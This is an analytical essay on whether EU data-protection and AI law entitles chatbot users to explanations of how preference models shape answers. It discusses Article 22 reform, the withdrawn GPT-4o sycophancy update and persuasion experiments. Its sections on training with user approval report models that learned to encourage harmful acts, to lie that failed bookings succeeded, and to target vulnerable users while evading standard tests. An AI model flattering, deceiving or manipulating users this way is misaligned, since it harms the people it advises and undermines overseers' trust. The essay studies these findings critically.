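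An age estimate involves no preference model, but it is a clear case of a chatbot score leading to a decision about a person. Suppose software calculates a 70% probability that a user is under 18, and the product then hides some material from her without anyone checking. The score is about an identified person, and the product acts on it. Letting an adult correct a mistake by showing identification gives her a way to contest the decision, but it doesn't show that a human was involved in making it.

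If the effect were significant, the company would have to give users more than a general notice. In 2022 Sweden's data protection authority fined the payment company Klarna over the information it gave about automated credit decisions. Mike reports that Klarna had listed the types of data it used, but that the authority also wanted it to disclose the circumstances that always lead to a refusal. A chatbot company that followed this standard would have to disclose what always causes it to treat someone as a child.

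In the employer's case, a recruiter gives an assistant 200 applications, asks for the best ten and invites those ten to interview. The ranking corresponds to SCHUFA's score, and the employer to the lender. Having the recruiter click "approve" each time would make little difference. If she read the applications herself and often departed from the ranking, Article 22 would probably not apply.

The employer has transparency duties to the applicants, but the chatbot company may not. SCHUFA scored people as its own business, whereas a chatbot company might be processing the applications only on the employer's instructions. The preference model used to train the assistant has an even less direct role in the ranking. If that training had taught the assistant to favour confident writing, the assistant might also rank confident applicants higher. That would help explain the ranking, but the training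 scores would not themselves be decisions about the applicants.

### The plan to rewrite Article 22

The Digital Omnibus would change Article 22 as well as the rules on AI training. Article 22 now gives a person "the right not to be subject to" a decision that a machine makes alone, with three exceptions. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing this with a rule that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only in those three situations. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, reads this as a change from a prohibition with limited exceptions to a permission with conditions.

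This change may matter less than EDRi fears, because a rule that allows something in only three situations still forbids it in all others. But the new wording could weaken the default that the CJEU relied on in *SCHUFA*, and companies would certainly cite it.

The Commission's other proposed change would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Today, a job applicant can object that automation was unnecessary because a recruiter could have read the applications. Under the proposal, that fact alone would no longer defeat the employer's claim of necessity. EDRi warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services.

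The Council's first compromise draft appeared to drop the Commission's change to the structure of Article 22, a move that EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. The draft mandate of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also appears to restore the right not to be subject to automated decisions. But under its recital 38, a company may still automate a decision that a human could also take. The Council seems to have rejected the Commission's new opening but kept the easier test for contracts.

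Recital 38 adds that when several automated solutions are equally effective, the company should use the less intrusive one. This could make it harder to justify a personalised preference model that infers users' tastes from old conversations, if letting them choose a tone from a menu worked as well. But the company could reply that people prefer the inferred version, so the two are not equally effective.

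Ambassadors failed to agree on a mandate on 7 October 2026, but two weeks later they adopted one (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The late changes Rijo describes concern trade secrets and a report on whether obligations for small companies are proportionate, so the June approach to Article 22 probably survived.

Neither the Commission's proposal nor the June draft redefines a decision or specifies when a score counts as one, so the six verdicts would probably stay the same. The reform would mainly affect systems that Article 22 already covers. An employer that follows an assistant's ranking would find it easier to rely on the contract exception, and so might a company that personalises its answers, if those answers had significant effects. The people affected would keep their existing safeguards, including the right to contest the result.

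In March 2026 the heads of state and government called for agreement on all pending omnibus packages before the end of the year. The European Parliament still has no position on this one. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The centre-right EPP is the largest group, and Rijo reports that noyb rated 248 of the EPP's amendments as weakening privacy. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the Parliament's talks have since paused because of divisions within the EPP. The Parliament may therefore miss the February date that *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* gave for its position.

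## Whether the effects on users are significant

Even if a court accepted that choosing between two drafts about a café is a decision about the woman who asked, Article 22 of the GDPR would apply only if that decision had a legal effect on her or "similarly significantly" affected her.

A legal effect is a change to someone's rights or legal status, such as the cancellation of a contract, the denial of child benefit or a refusal of entry at a border. A chatbot's answer rarely makes such a change. If bad advice leads a tenant to miss the deadline for contesting an eviction, she loses her right because the deadline passed, even though the advice caused her to miss it. A user would usually have to rely on the other half of the test.

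### The threshold

The main guidance is the regulators' 2017 guidelines, which the European Data Protection Board endorsed at its first plenary meeting (EDPB, *Automated decision-making and profiling*). Under these guidelines, a decision is significant if it could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact on them, or, at the extreme, exclude or discriminate against them. The examples are decisions about credit, health services, jobs and university places.

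The word "potential" helps users, because the woman would not have to prove that the praise cost her money. The guidelines are less clear about how large the effect must be. One passage requires only that it be "worthy of attention". Another says it must be comparable to a legal effect, because the GDPR added the word "similarly", which was not in the 1995 directive it replaced. Advice on whether to apologise to a sister is often worthy of attention, but its effect is hard to compare with losing a contract. The examples fit the stricter reading, and a court would probably adopt it.

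Advertising is the closest comparison in the guidelines, since it also works by influencing what people choose. A fashion advert shown to women in Brussels aged 25 to 35 would typically fall below the threshold. Whether an advert reaches the threshold depends on how intrusive the profiling is, what the person expects and wants, how the advert is delivered, and whether the advertiser uses knowledge of the person's vulnerabilities. Processing that hardly affects most people may still seriously affect a few who are vulnerable. The guidelines give the example of someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees adverts for high-interest loans, signs up and falls further into debt.

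An ordinary preference model that ranks drafts involves little profiling, which weighs against finding a significant effect. Users' expectations and the way the answer is delivered weigh in favour. People know that an advert is meant to sell them something, but a user who asks for an honest opinion has no reason to think that the product picked it for its popularity, and she sees no other opinion. Vulnerability matters most when the preference model is personalised. If the company's records show that the woman has debts and comes back after encouragement, and the model then gives higher scores to drafts that encourage her to borrow for the café, her case looks a lot like the loan example.

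Businesses seem to know how much depends on Article 22. Companies and business associations concentrated on Article 22, advertising restrictions and age checks when the EDPB consulted on guidelines about how the GDPR fits with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (EDPB, 2026).

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of user approval changing a major chatbot is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

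OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores the list of the café's risks 1 point above the praise, while the thumbs signal scores the praise 1.5 points above the list. If the thumbs signal has a fifth of the weight, the list scores 0.5 points higher overall. If it has half the weight, the praise scores 0.25 points higher, even though both signals still give each answer the same score.

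Before launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests (which give different versions to different users) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though their concern was more about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users too much, and no evaluation in the launch process measured it. OpenAI chose to follow the users' approval over the testers' impressions, which it later described as "the wrong call".

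The A/B tests were unlikely to settle the matter. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on all three, so good results were as consistent with flattery as with better answers.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the assistant receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about another 24 hours. Besides flattering users, the withdrawn model had, by OpenAI's account, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said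 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

This episode is good evidence that a training signal can change what a very large number of people read, and that the company's own checks can miss the change, but it is weaker evidence of a significant effect on any one person. OpenAI gave no figures on how many answers changed or what people did after reading them. The episode also cannot show how much the thumbs signal contributed, because several things changed at once. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and added that users' stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse.

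### Experiments that change the scoring

Measuring a preference model's effect on users requires comparing the answers they got with the answers they would have got without it. Most research on chatbots' influence instead compares finished assistants with other sources of persuasion, such as adverts or human debaters. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions. Such results suggest that chatbots are at least as influential as adverts, but we can't tell from them how much of that influence comes from preference training.

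Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, ran a much cleaner comparison on real users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes tests in which the chatbot usually wrote four replies to each message and a scoring model picked one, while a control group used the same chatbot without the scoring model. The scoring model predicted users' behaviour rather than annotators' choices. One version predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether she would keep the reply rather than ask for a new one, and a third whether she would do both.

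The scoring lengthened conversations by up to 70%. In a thirty-day test, the version that predicted both whether users would keep talking and whether they would be satisfied with the reply raised the share of new users active on day 30 by 30.3%. This is a relative increase, as from 10 in 100 users to about 13. The version that predicted only continued talking lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised retention by 12.1%. The version that predicted only satisfaction lengthened them by 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. The underlying chatbot was the same, but people used it differently depending on what the company chose to score.

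The paper is unfinished, with an X in place of some numbers, and the chatbot was far weaker than those of 2026. A bigger problem is that retention does not necessarily mean harm. Someone who returns every day for a month may be lonely and glad of the company, or may be neglecting her friends. The scoring changed her behaviour, which is one of the factors the guidelines mention, but a good television series does that too, so a change in behaviour alone does not show that the effect is significant.

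Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used a similar method to change people's minds. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with language models instructed to persuade them on a political issue, and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. In some conversations, a second model, trained to predict changes in belief, chose each reply from at least 12 candidates. It was not strictly a preference model, because it predicted persuasion rather than approval, but it selected replies at the same point as a preference model that ranks drafts while a user waits.

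With open models, choosing replies this way moved opinions by a further 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. With the leading commercial models of the time, the further shift in opinion averaged only about 0.63 points, and there was none in one of the two experiments. The researchers suggest that commercial models produce more consistent replies, which leaves the scoring model less to choose from.

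In the café example, the figure of 94% praise from four drafts assumed that each draft was as likely to list the risks as to praise the plan. If training has already made almost every draft praise the plan, ranking them changes very little.

Training can make a larger difference. The experiments included two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be equal in scale and to differ only in the later stages of training. The March 2025 version moved opinions by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether a preference model was responsible. But if the larger effects do come from training, Article 22 is poorly suited to address them, because a decision about a person is hardest to identify at that stage.

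The researchers personalised some models by giving them information about the participant, and in one condition the scoring model used that information too. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. A personalised preference model therefore need not influence people much more than an ordinary one, at least on political issues in a single sitting.

### Training on approval

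The average effect on users can be small even when the effect on a few of them is large. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users, without a separate preference model. In one setting, a user told a chatbot therapist that she was tempted by drugs or violence. When all the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it within a few rounds. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

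The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward bad advice. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to give bad advice to that 2% and sensible advice to everyone else. It still did so when the descriptions did not call the users gullible, so it could pick up on other cues. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored no worse than before the training.

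The usual remedies were unreliable. The researchers mixed safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this didn't help much. When they had another model filter out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them.

The starting model behaved well in nearly all of these settings, so the experiment isolates the effect of the feedback unusually well. But language models played the users, and the researchers decided what those users would reward, so the experiment shows what training on approval can produce, but not how often this happens in real products. The result is more worrying if a few real users would reward advice that harms them.

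Many ordinary people seem to reward advice that flatters them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

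People who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who received disapproving answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattering ones.

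These are large effects for one conversation, but flattery may not account for all of them, because no group received a neutral answer. The researchers had found that people often took neutral answers as approval, so they compared endorsement with disapproval. Some of the gap could come from participants who became more willing to apologise because a chatbot told them they were wrong. The researchers also mainly measured intentions, and people don't always do what they say they will.

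The researchers set the chatbots' behaviour themselves, so the experiments measure the effect of flattering answers, not the cause of the flattery. But the participants' quality ratings suggest a cause, because the same ratings from annotators would have trained a preference model to score flattering answers higher. Inspections of real preference models can test this more directly.

In one of the experiments, participants trusted an answer less when they believed an AI system rather than a person had written it, but the answer influenced their judgment just as much. A notice that only tells users a preference model is in use might not reduce the system's influence on them either.

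### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The best evidence against strong claims about hidden influence is a field experiment with 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and gave participants four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

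Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the payment had been on a ballot, the covert argument would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 95% confidence interval for the covert argument's shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true shift could be zero.

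Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations and never mentioned it to 40% of the group, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. But the effect was small even among people who received the argument, at an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments as people with the fewest openings, and were no more persuaded.

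The experiment tested a system prompt, not a preference model, and Velez and colleagues acknowledge that training could make a chatbot more persuasive. But they also used an open preference model to score covert and openly persuasive replies to the same messages, and the covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. An assistant trained to please people would therefore tend to avoid the open arguing that changes minds, so a preference model might even limit a chatbot's political influence.

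Personal advice is different because the woman with the café plan raises the subject herself and the flattering answer agrees with her, so the chatbot doesn't have to wait for an opening or overcome her resistance. The study is a good reason to doubt that hidden scoring is changing how people vote, but a much weaker reason to doubt that flattery affects how they judge their own plans.

### One person or very many

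On this evidence, a choice between two drafts would rarely meet the threshold of Article 22. As a rough estimate, the chance that a court would find a significant effect in an ordinary conversation is below 10%. The chance might be about 50% if a personalised preference model repeatedly favoured replies that encouraged a user to borrow when the company's records showed that she was in debt. Conversations about illness or suicide could also qualify, even without personalisation, because one bad answer could do permanent damage.

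Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to stop taking his medication, and the product discards a draft telling him to call his doctor and shows him one that calls his decision brave. The effect on him could be very large, and an explanation would help him or his family by revealing the discarded draft. If a chatbot instead shifted the votes of a million people by one percentage point, those 10,000 votes could decide a close election, but nobody could tell whose votes they were, and most of the million would have nothing to complain about.

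Article 22 of the GDPR covers a significant effect on one person much better than tiny effects on many people. It requires a significant effect on "him or her", and nothing in the test allows a court to add up tiny effects on 500 million users. Whether the law should still give each of those users a right to an explanation is a separate question.

The practical case against it is that a single conversation provides neither enough evidence nor an adequate remedy. If the woman contests the praise for her café, she may get a better answer, but the assistant will keep answering other users as before. She also can't tell from one answer whether it praises too generously, since her plan may be good. Cheng and colleagues needed more than 11,000 prompts and a human baseline to show that models endorse people too readily. They call for audits of behaviour before release, and Velez and colleagues suggest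 that independent auditors could detect covert persuasion by tracking changes in the answers to the same prompts. The EU's duties on systemic risk also apply above the level of the single conversation.

Defenders of an individual right can answer that such rights often have collective results. CK's complaint about one phone contract led to a ruling that applies throughout the EU. A right that anyone can use doesn't depend on whether a regulator has the time or political support to act. A company that might have to explain any answer also has a reason to keep records that an auditor could use. Average results can also obscure effects on a small group of users. OpenAI's A/B tests looked good before the GPT-4o launch, and standard tests didn't detect what happened to the 2% of users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. A complaint from one of those users might have revealed it.

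But those users were the ones who clicked thumbs-up. CK knew that she had lost a contract, whereas someone whose chatbot encourages a harmful habit may be delighted with it, and would then be very unlikely to ask for an explanation. Article 80 of the GDPR partly solves this, because non-profit groups can complain on a person's behalf, and member states may let them act without that person's instructions. But the group would still have to find out that the person had been affected.

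An individual right therefore seems well suited to serious personal decisions in which a preference model rejected a draft that the person could be shown. For small effects on very many people, it would mostly offer explanations that nobody has a reason to request, and audits of the assistant's behaviour look more promising. However, these audits would have to be more thorough than the standard tests. Williams and colleagues conclude that finding targeted harm may require checking the model's answers on the kinds of conversation it was trained on. Normally only the developer has those conversations, so an outside auditor would need access to them.

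## Whether the reasons for explaining decisions carry over

Current European law does not entitle most chatbot users to an explanation of how a preference model affected the answers they receive, but legislators could extend it. Whether they should depends on why people deserve explanations of decisions. Philosophers and lawyers give several reasons, and a reason for explaining a refused loan may not justify explaining a chatbot's pleasing answer.

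Suppose a man with three months of savings and no other offer asks a chatbot whether to leave his job, and it is obvious from his message that he wants to go. The chatbot tells him that he has outgrown the place and should trust himself, and he is delighted. Suppose also that a preference model is partly responsible for this answer. It was trained on the choices of annotators, who tended to prefer agreement, so it gave a lower score to the advice to find another job first.

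### Contesting a mistake

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, judge an explanation by what it lets a person do. A lender can tell an applicant that it refused her because she earns £30,000, and that it would have lent to her at £45,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, the kind that the CJEU suggested might be enough for CK. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

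1. A person needs to be able to understand an automated decision about her, contest it if it is adverse, and get a better result next time.
2. Knowing which facts would have changed the result helps her do these things.
3. The company can tell her this without revealing how its software works.
4. It should therefore tell her.

They would also apply this to favourable decisions and to decisions without significant effects, so the legal threshold that excludes most chatbot answers would not matter.

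The first premise doesn't fit the man's case well. A loan applicant whose file contains someone else's debt can point to the error and demand a new decision. The man could do something similar if the chatbot had stored a false note that he had two years of savings, but otherwise he has nothing to overturn. The chatbot didn't make him resign, he can ignore its advice, and no record shows what the right advice was. He also doesn't want to contest the answer, because he likes it.

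The second premise is stronger. The company might tell him that the chatbot would probably have advised him to look for another job first if he had not mentioned how unhappy he was. He would learn that the advice depended on his mood rather than his savings, which is worth knowing before he resigns. But he could find this out by asking again in neutral words. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, favour explanations that let people explore a system by trying different inputs, and a chatbot already allows that.

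One retry is a poor test, though. If the chatbot recommends leaving in 80% of its answers to his original message and 50% of its answers to a neutral one, he has an even chance of getting the same advice when he retries with the neutral message. Asking the chatbot for its reasons may not help either. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that current methods of explaining AI outputs, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, are often unreliable.

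Counterfactuals of this kind also change the person's facts while keeping the company's standard fixed. That suits a loan applicant, who mostly wants to meet the lender's standard. The man's problem is the standard, because it rewards agreement. He needs to know whether an assistant trained without that reward would have told him to look first. The company could find out only by training such an assistant and comparing the two, and the result would be as useful to millions of other users as to him.

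### Acting under rules one can understand

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people who are not given explanations for decisions about them cannot engage in "informed self-advocacy", which means they can't influence the rules, plan around them, or hold anyone to account for mistakes. In her examples, Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial* never learns what he is accused of, and colleagues of Sarah Bax, a maths teacher in Washington, D.C., lost their jobs partly because of a scoring model that nobody could explain to them.

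Her argument rests on a general account of rights. A right exists if it protects a weighty and widespread interest against a threat, nothing else protects that interest as well, and everyone can reasonably accept the burdens it imposes. She argues that people have such an interest in informed self-advocacy within hierarchical institutions they cannot avoid, that opaque decisions threaten this interest, and that explanations are necessary to protect it. The burdens are acceptable because decision-makers need only outline the relevant rules, with the main reasons for them or the behaviour that usually satisfies them, and people can get free expert help in using this information. She concludes that people have a right to explanation.

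The man's employer fits this description, since it sets his tasks and can punish him. The chatbot company has no such authority over him, and he can ask his sister or another chatbot instead. However, Vredenburgh also counts institutions that unavoidably exercise manipulative power. Cheng and colleagues' comparison of 11 models suggests that flattery is widespread, and switching assistants won't help much if all the leading ones flatter people. Even so, he can ignore the advice or check it with his sister, so it is hardly unavoidable, and Vredenburgh's argument does not give him a right to an explanation.

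The user could still use the kind of explanation she describes, even though no rule decides whether he gets a benefit and he has nothing to comply with. If he knew that the company had trained the assistant partly to give answers people like, he could give less weight to its agreement with him. That training rule is the same for every user, and the company could publish it once.

The interest in influencing rules applies less obviously. Vredenburgh points out that people could not sensibly comment on the US government's plan to repeal net neutrality without knowing what the rule did and why officials wanted to change it. Chatbot users contribute to a rule whenever a company trains on their thumbs-up clicks, usually without knowing what they are contributing to. If the man knew that his click might lead the assistant to tell other people to resign, he might not click. Vredenburgh adds that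 people generally have no claim to an equal say in a private institution, though they have an interest in having their interests taken into account.

She also suggests that explanations matter less when decision-makers use different criteria, for example when a government requires banks to use several credit-scoring models. Assistants trained to different standards would help the man in the same way, because he could compare their advice.

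### Respect for the person

Kaminski (2019), in *Binary Governance*, separates the concern for dignity from the concern for preventing errors. In the extracts on Wikibase Personal data, she distinguishes three versions of the dignity concern: that letting a machine decide about a human treats the human as an object, that sorting people into categories ignores them as individuals, and that secret profiling narrows people's choices and can manipulate them. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, defend the related view that decision-makers owe people "duties of consideration" and that using automated systems sometimes violates them.

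The argument is that anyone who decides about a person must consider her as an individual, that an opaque system may fail to do so, and that she therefore has a complaint against its use. Even the first premise is hard to apply to an ordinary preference model, which scores the advice rather than the person receiving it.

The concern about manipulation fits him better. He asked what he should do, and the answer partly reflects what people enjoy hearing. A friend who advised him that way would not be taking him seriously. If the friend later explained, "I said it because I knew you'd like it", the man would understand the advice better but still have reason to be angry. Respect requires honest advice, and a later explanation does little to replace it.

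However, if the preference model is personalised, the user has a claim to know what view the company has formed of him, even if the advice he gets turns out well. For example, the company's records might show that he comes back after encouragement, and its software might use them to choose what he reads about his own career. The company would then have acted on a view of him without telling him what it was.

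### Whether the company governs its users

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, is less concerned with what a company owes the man than with what it owes everyone. He argues:

1. Governments and companies use computer systems to govern people, which means to settle on, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution works.
2. When the stakes are high, those who govern must follow proper procedures and have the authority to do so.
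3. They meet this standard only if reasonably competent members of the public can tell that they do.
4. The public can't tell without an explanation of how decisions come about and who makes them.
5. Those who govern therefore owe the public an explanation.

Lazar supports the third premise by imagining a town that secretly picks 100 residents at random to be litter constables and keeps no record of the choice. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some litter. Nobody can establish that she has any authority, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any.

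The company clearly has power over the man in Lazar's sense of one-way control, which includes shaping someone's attitudes when he cannot do the same in return. The company might object that its users are in control, because the preference model only learned what people like, but someone at the company decides how much their approval should count. Google defended itself in a similar way in 2004, when its search engine ranked an antisemitic website first for the word "Jew". According to Edwards and Veale, it attributed the result to the preferences of a group of searchers rather than to any judgment of its own. But someone at Google had decided that searchers' behaviour should affect the ranking.

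Governing is narrower than power. When a chatbot refuses a request, the company is enforcing a rule about what people may do with its product, and Lazar's examples are of this kind. He complains that users can't tell why GPT-4 refuses a prompt, and he welcomes Anthropic's publication of a constitution for Claude but objects that it's still unclear how Claude applies it. A chatbot that tells a man to trust himself isn't enforcing a rule, so the first premise fails for his conversation.

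The reasons for explaining decisions carry over more plausibly to the policy behind a conversation than to the conversation itself. Lazar observes that a platform's decision to promote one post may matter little, while all such decisions together shape public debate. He thinks explaining the system is then more urgent than explaining each result. Similarly, by choosing how strongly to reward agreement, a company decides how frank an adviser hundreds of millions of people will have. I would call this power high-stakes in aggregate but governing only in a loose sense, so the case for explanation is weaker than it is for a court or a welfare agency. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) likewise calls for a public framework that ordinary people can understand, without requiring that every output be open to detailed examination.

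Not everyone accepts the third premise. According to *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, opacity makes rule by algorithm illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties to the public. On this view, a secret preference model that produced good career advice would not wrong anyone.

Lazar accepts some opacity in medicine, where trials show whether a treatment works, we have reason to trust doctors, and their interests align with ours. Career advice only partly meets these conditions. A company could randomly give some users franker advice and ask them six months later how they were doing, but it would never learn how this man would have fared with different advice. The company's interests also diverge from his if pleased customers come back more often.

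### Newspapers and shops

One objection is that a chatbot company that makes its product encouraging because people enjoy it owes its customers no more explanation than other businesses do. A newspaper writes headlines that its readers will like, and a shop plays music that keeps people browsing, but neither owes its customers an account of how it pleases them. This is a moral objection, separate from any constitutional right to free speech.

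Much of what preference models influence is style. The man would not care if he learned that his answer came in short paragraphs because annotators prefer them, but he would probably want a second opinion if he learned that he was advised to resign because people like being agreed with. Roughly, a feature seems to be merely style if learning the reason for it would not change how much a sensible user relied on the answer.

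The larger scale of chatbots is a stronger reply to the objection when combined with the privacy of their answers. Scale alone is a weak reply, since a hit song also reaches hundreds of millions of people. Everyone who buys a newspaper sees the same front page, so rivals and critics can point out its slant. Only the person who asks a chatbot a question sees its answer, and they don't know whether thousands of others got the same one.

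Another reply is that preference models can be personalised. A shop assistant who says that a coat suits you also adapts her flattery to you, but she soon forgets most customers, while a company with a personalised preference model could keep a record of millions. This reply applies only to personalised models, and even then it should rest on the secret use of the record rather than on extra persuasive power, because personalisation added little in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments.

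The best reply is that the influence is hidden. People know that a tabloid is written to sell copies and that the shop assistant wants to sell the coat, and they can allow for it. The man has no similar reason to suspect that approval helped shape his advice. If the company stated in general terms what it trained the AI assistant to do, he would be in roughly the same position as the tabloid's readers. The statement might not protect him much, since Cheng and colleagues' participants were influenced even by answers they trusted less, but critics and competitors could still use it.

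The company might also say that the man agreed to its terms. Lazar answers that consent counts only if people have a reasonable alternative, and that giving up digital services altogether is too burdensome to be one. That answer is good for platforms that host someone's whole social life, but less so for career advice, which the man could get from a colleague.

### Oversight by institutions

Edwards and Veale doubt that individual explanations achieve much, even for loan decisions. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use them, and those who can may still be unable to change the system. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", similar to the pretence that people control their data by ticking a box under a privacy policy. In their follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2017), they call for more attention to impact assessments and to agencies that act on users' behalf.

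The premises about time and expertise also hold for the man, and like the woman with the café plan, he cannot detect a pattern from one answer. Edwards and Veale describe how Latanya Sweeney searched for 2,184 racially associated names. On one of the two websites she examined, a name associated with Black people was 25% more likely to bring up an advert suggesting an arrest record. A single advert could not have shown this pattern. The harm fell on a group, and Edwards and Veale doubt that Google had made a decision about any particular person.

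Preference data strengthens this argument. Viljoen argues in *Democratic Data* that the point of collecting data in a digital economy is to relate people to one another as populations, and that rights of individual control overlook this. The advice the man receives depends on strangers' choices, and controlling his own data gives him no say over those choices.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that a right to most kinds of explanation would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than other ways of getting what we want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare to support a right.

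Kaminski wants both individual rights and institutional oversight. An audit can find errors and bias, but she argues that only individual rights fully address concerns about dignity and about whether a decision has a legitimate basis. She also warns that oversight shared between companies and regulators will fail without some accountability to the public. Under the GDPR, that accountability may have to come from individual disclosures, many of them pieced together by journalists or campaign groups.

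That could work for preference models, but it is roundabout. Many users would have to ask why they received encouraging career advice, and a newspaper would have to notice that the explanations matched. It would be quicker for the company to publish what it rewards, though the statement would have to be intelligible. *Beyond transparency*, which concerns governments' use of algorithms, argues that both counterfactuals and transparency leave people dependent in new ways, and proposes explanations that help the public scrutinise power and assign responsibility. For a preference model, this would mean disclosing who decided how much approval should count, and why.

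### Which reasons support which duty

When a personalised preference model chooses the man's advice, respect for the person supports an individual right to ask what the company's record of him contains and how it affected the answer. Wachter and colleagues' reasons also apply, because the record may be wrong and he could correct it. Their reasons also give some support to a right to see a draft that the product discarded while he waited. Neither respect for the person nor these reasons give much support to an individual right if the company used an ordinary preference model only in training.

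The case for public disclosure rests mainly on hidden influence and the need for institutional oversight. Vredenburgh's and Lazar's arguments strengthen that case but do not settle it, because people can avoid a chatbot company and it does not clearly govern anyone. Their arguments also help specify that a disclosure should cover the standard, the reasons for it and the people responsible. Oversight also requires auditors to be able to check whether the disclosure is true.

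The objection to machines deciding about humans does not support either duty here, because the man makes the decision himself. The interest in knowing how to qualify for a loan or a job does not support them either, because he isn't applying for anything. The complaint that he got bad advice does not support either duty by itself, because the direct remedy for bad advice is better advice.

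## European duties to state what a system optimises for

The woman with the café plan has a right to an explanation under the GDPR only if a machine made a significant decision about her, and it probably did not. Objective disclosure, which means telling the public or a regulator what a company built a system to optimise for, avoids that problem. A statement such as "we rewarded answers that people liked" is true or false regardless of what any user asks. Disclosure can cover a preference model that the company deleted before launch as well as one that ranks drafts while she waits, but it can't explain why she got a particular answer.

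Two EU laws contain duties of this kind. Under the AI Act of 2024, chatbot companies must answer almost exactly the question of what their systems optimise for, but very few people may read the answer. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 requires online platforms to explain publicly how they choose what to show, but legislators wrote that duty with feeds and search results in mind.

### What companies must record about training

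Article 53 of the AI Act covers companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks. These companies must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training content. Annex XI lists what the documentation must include, such as the training methods, the key design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for".

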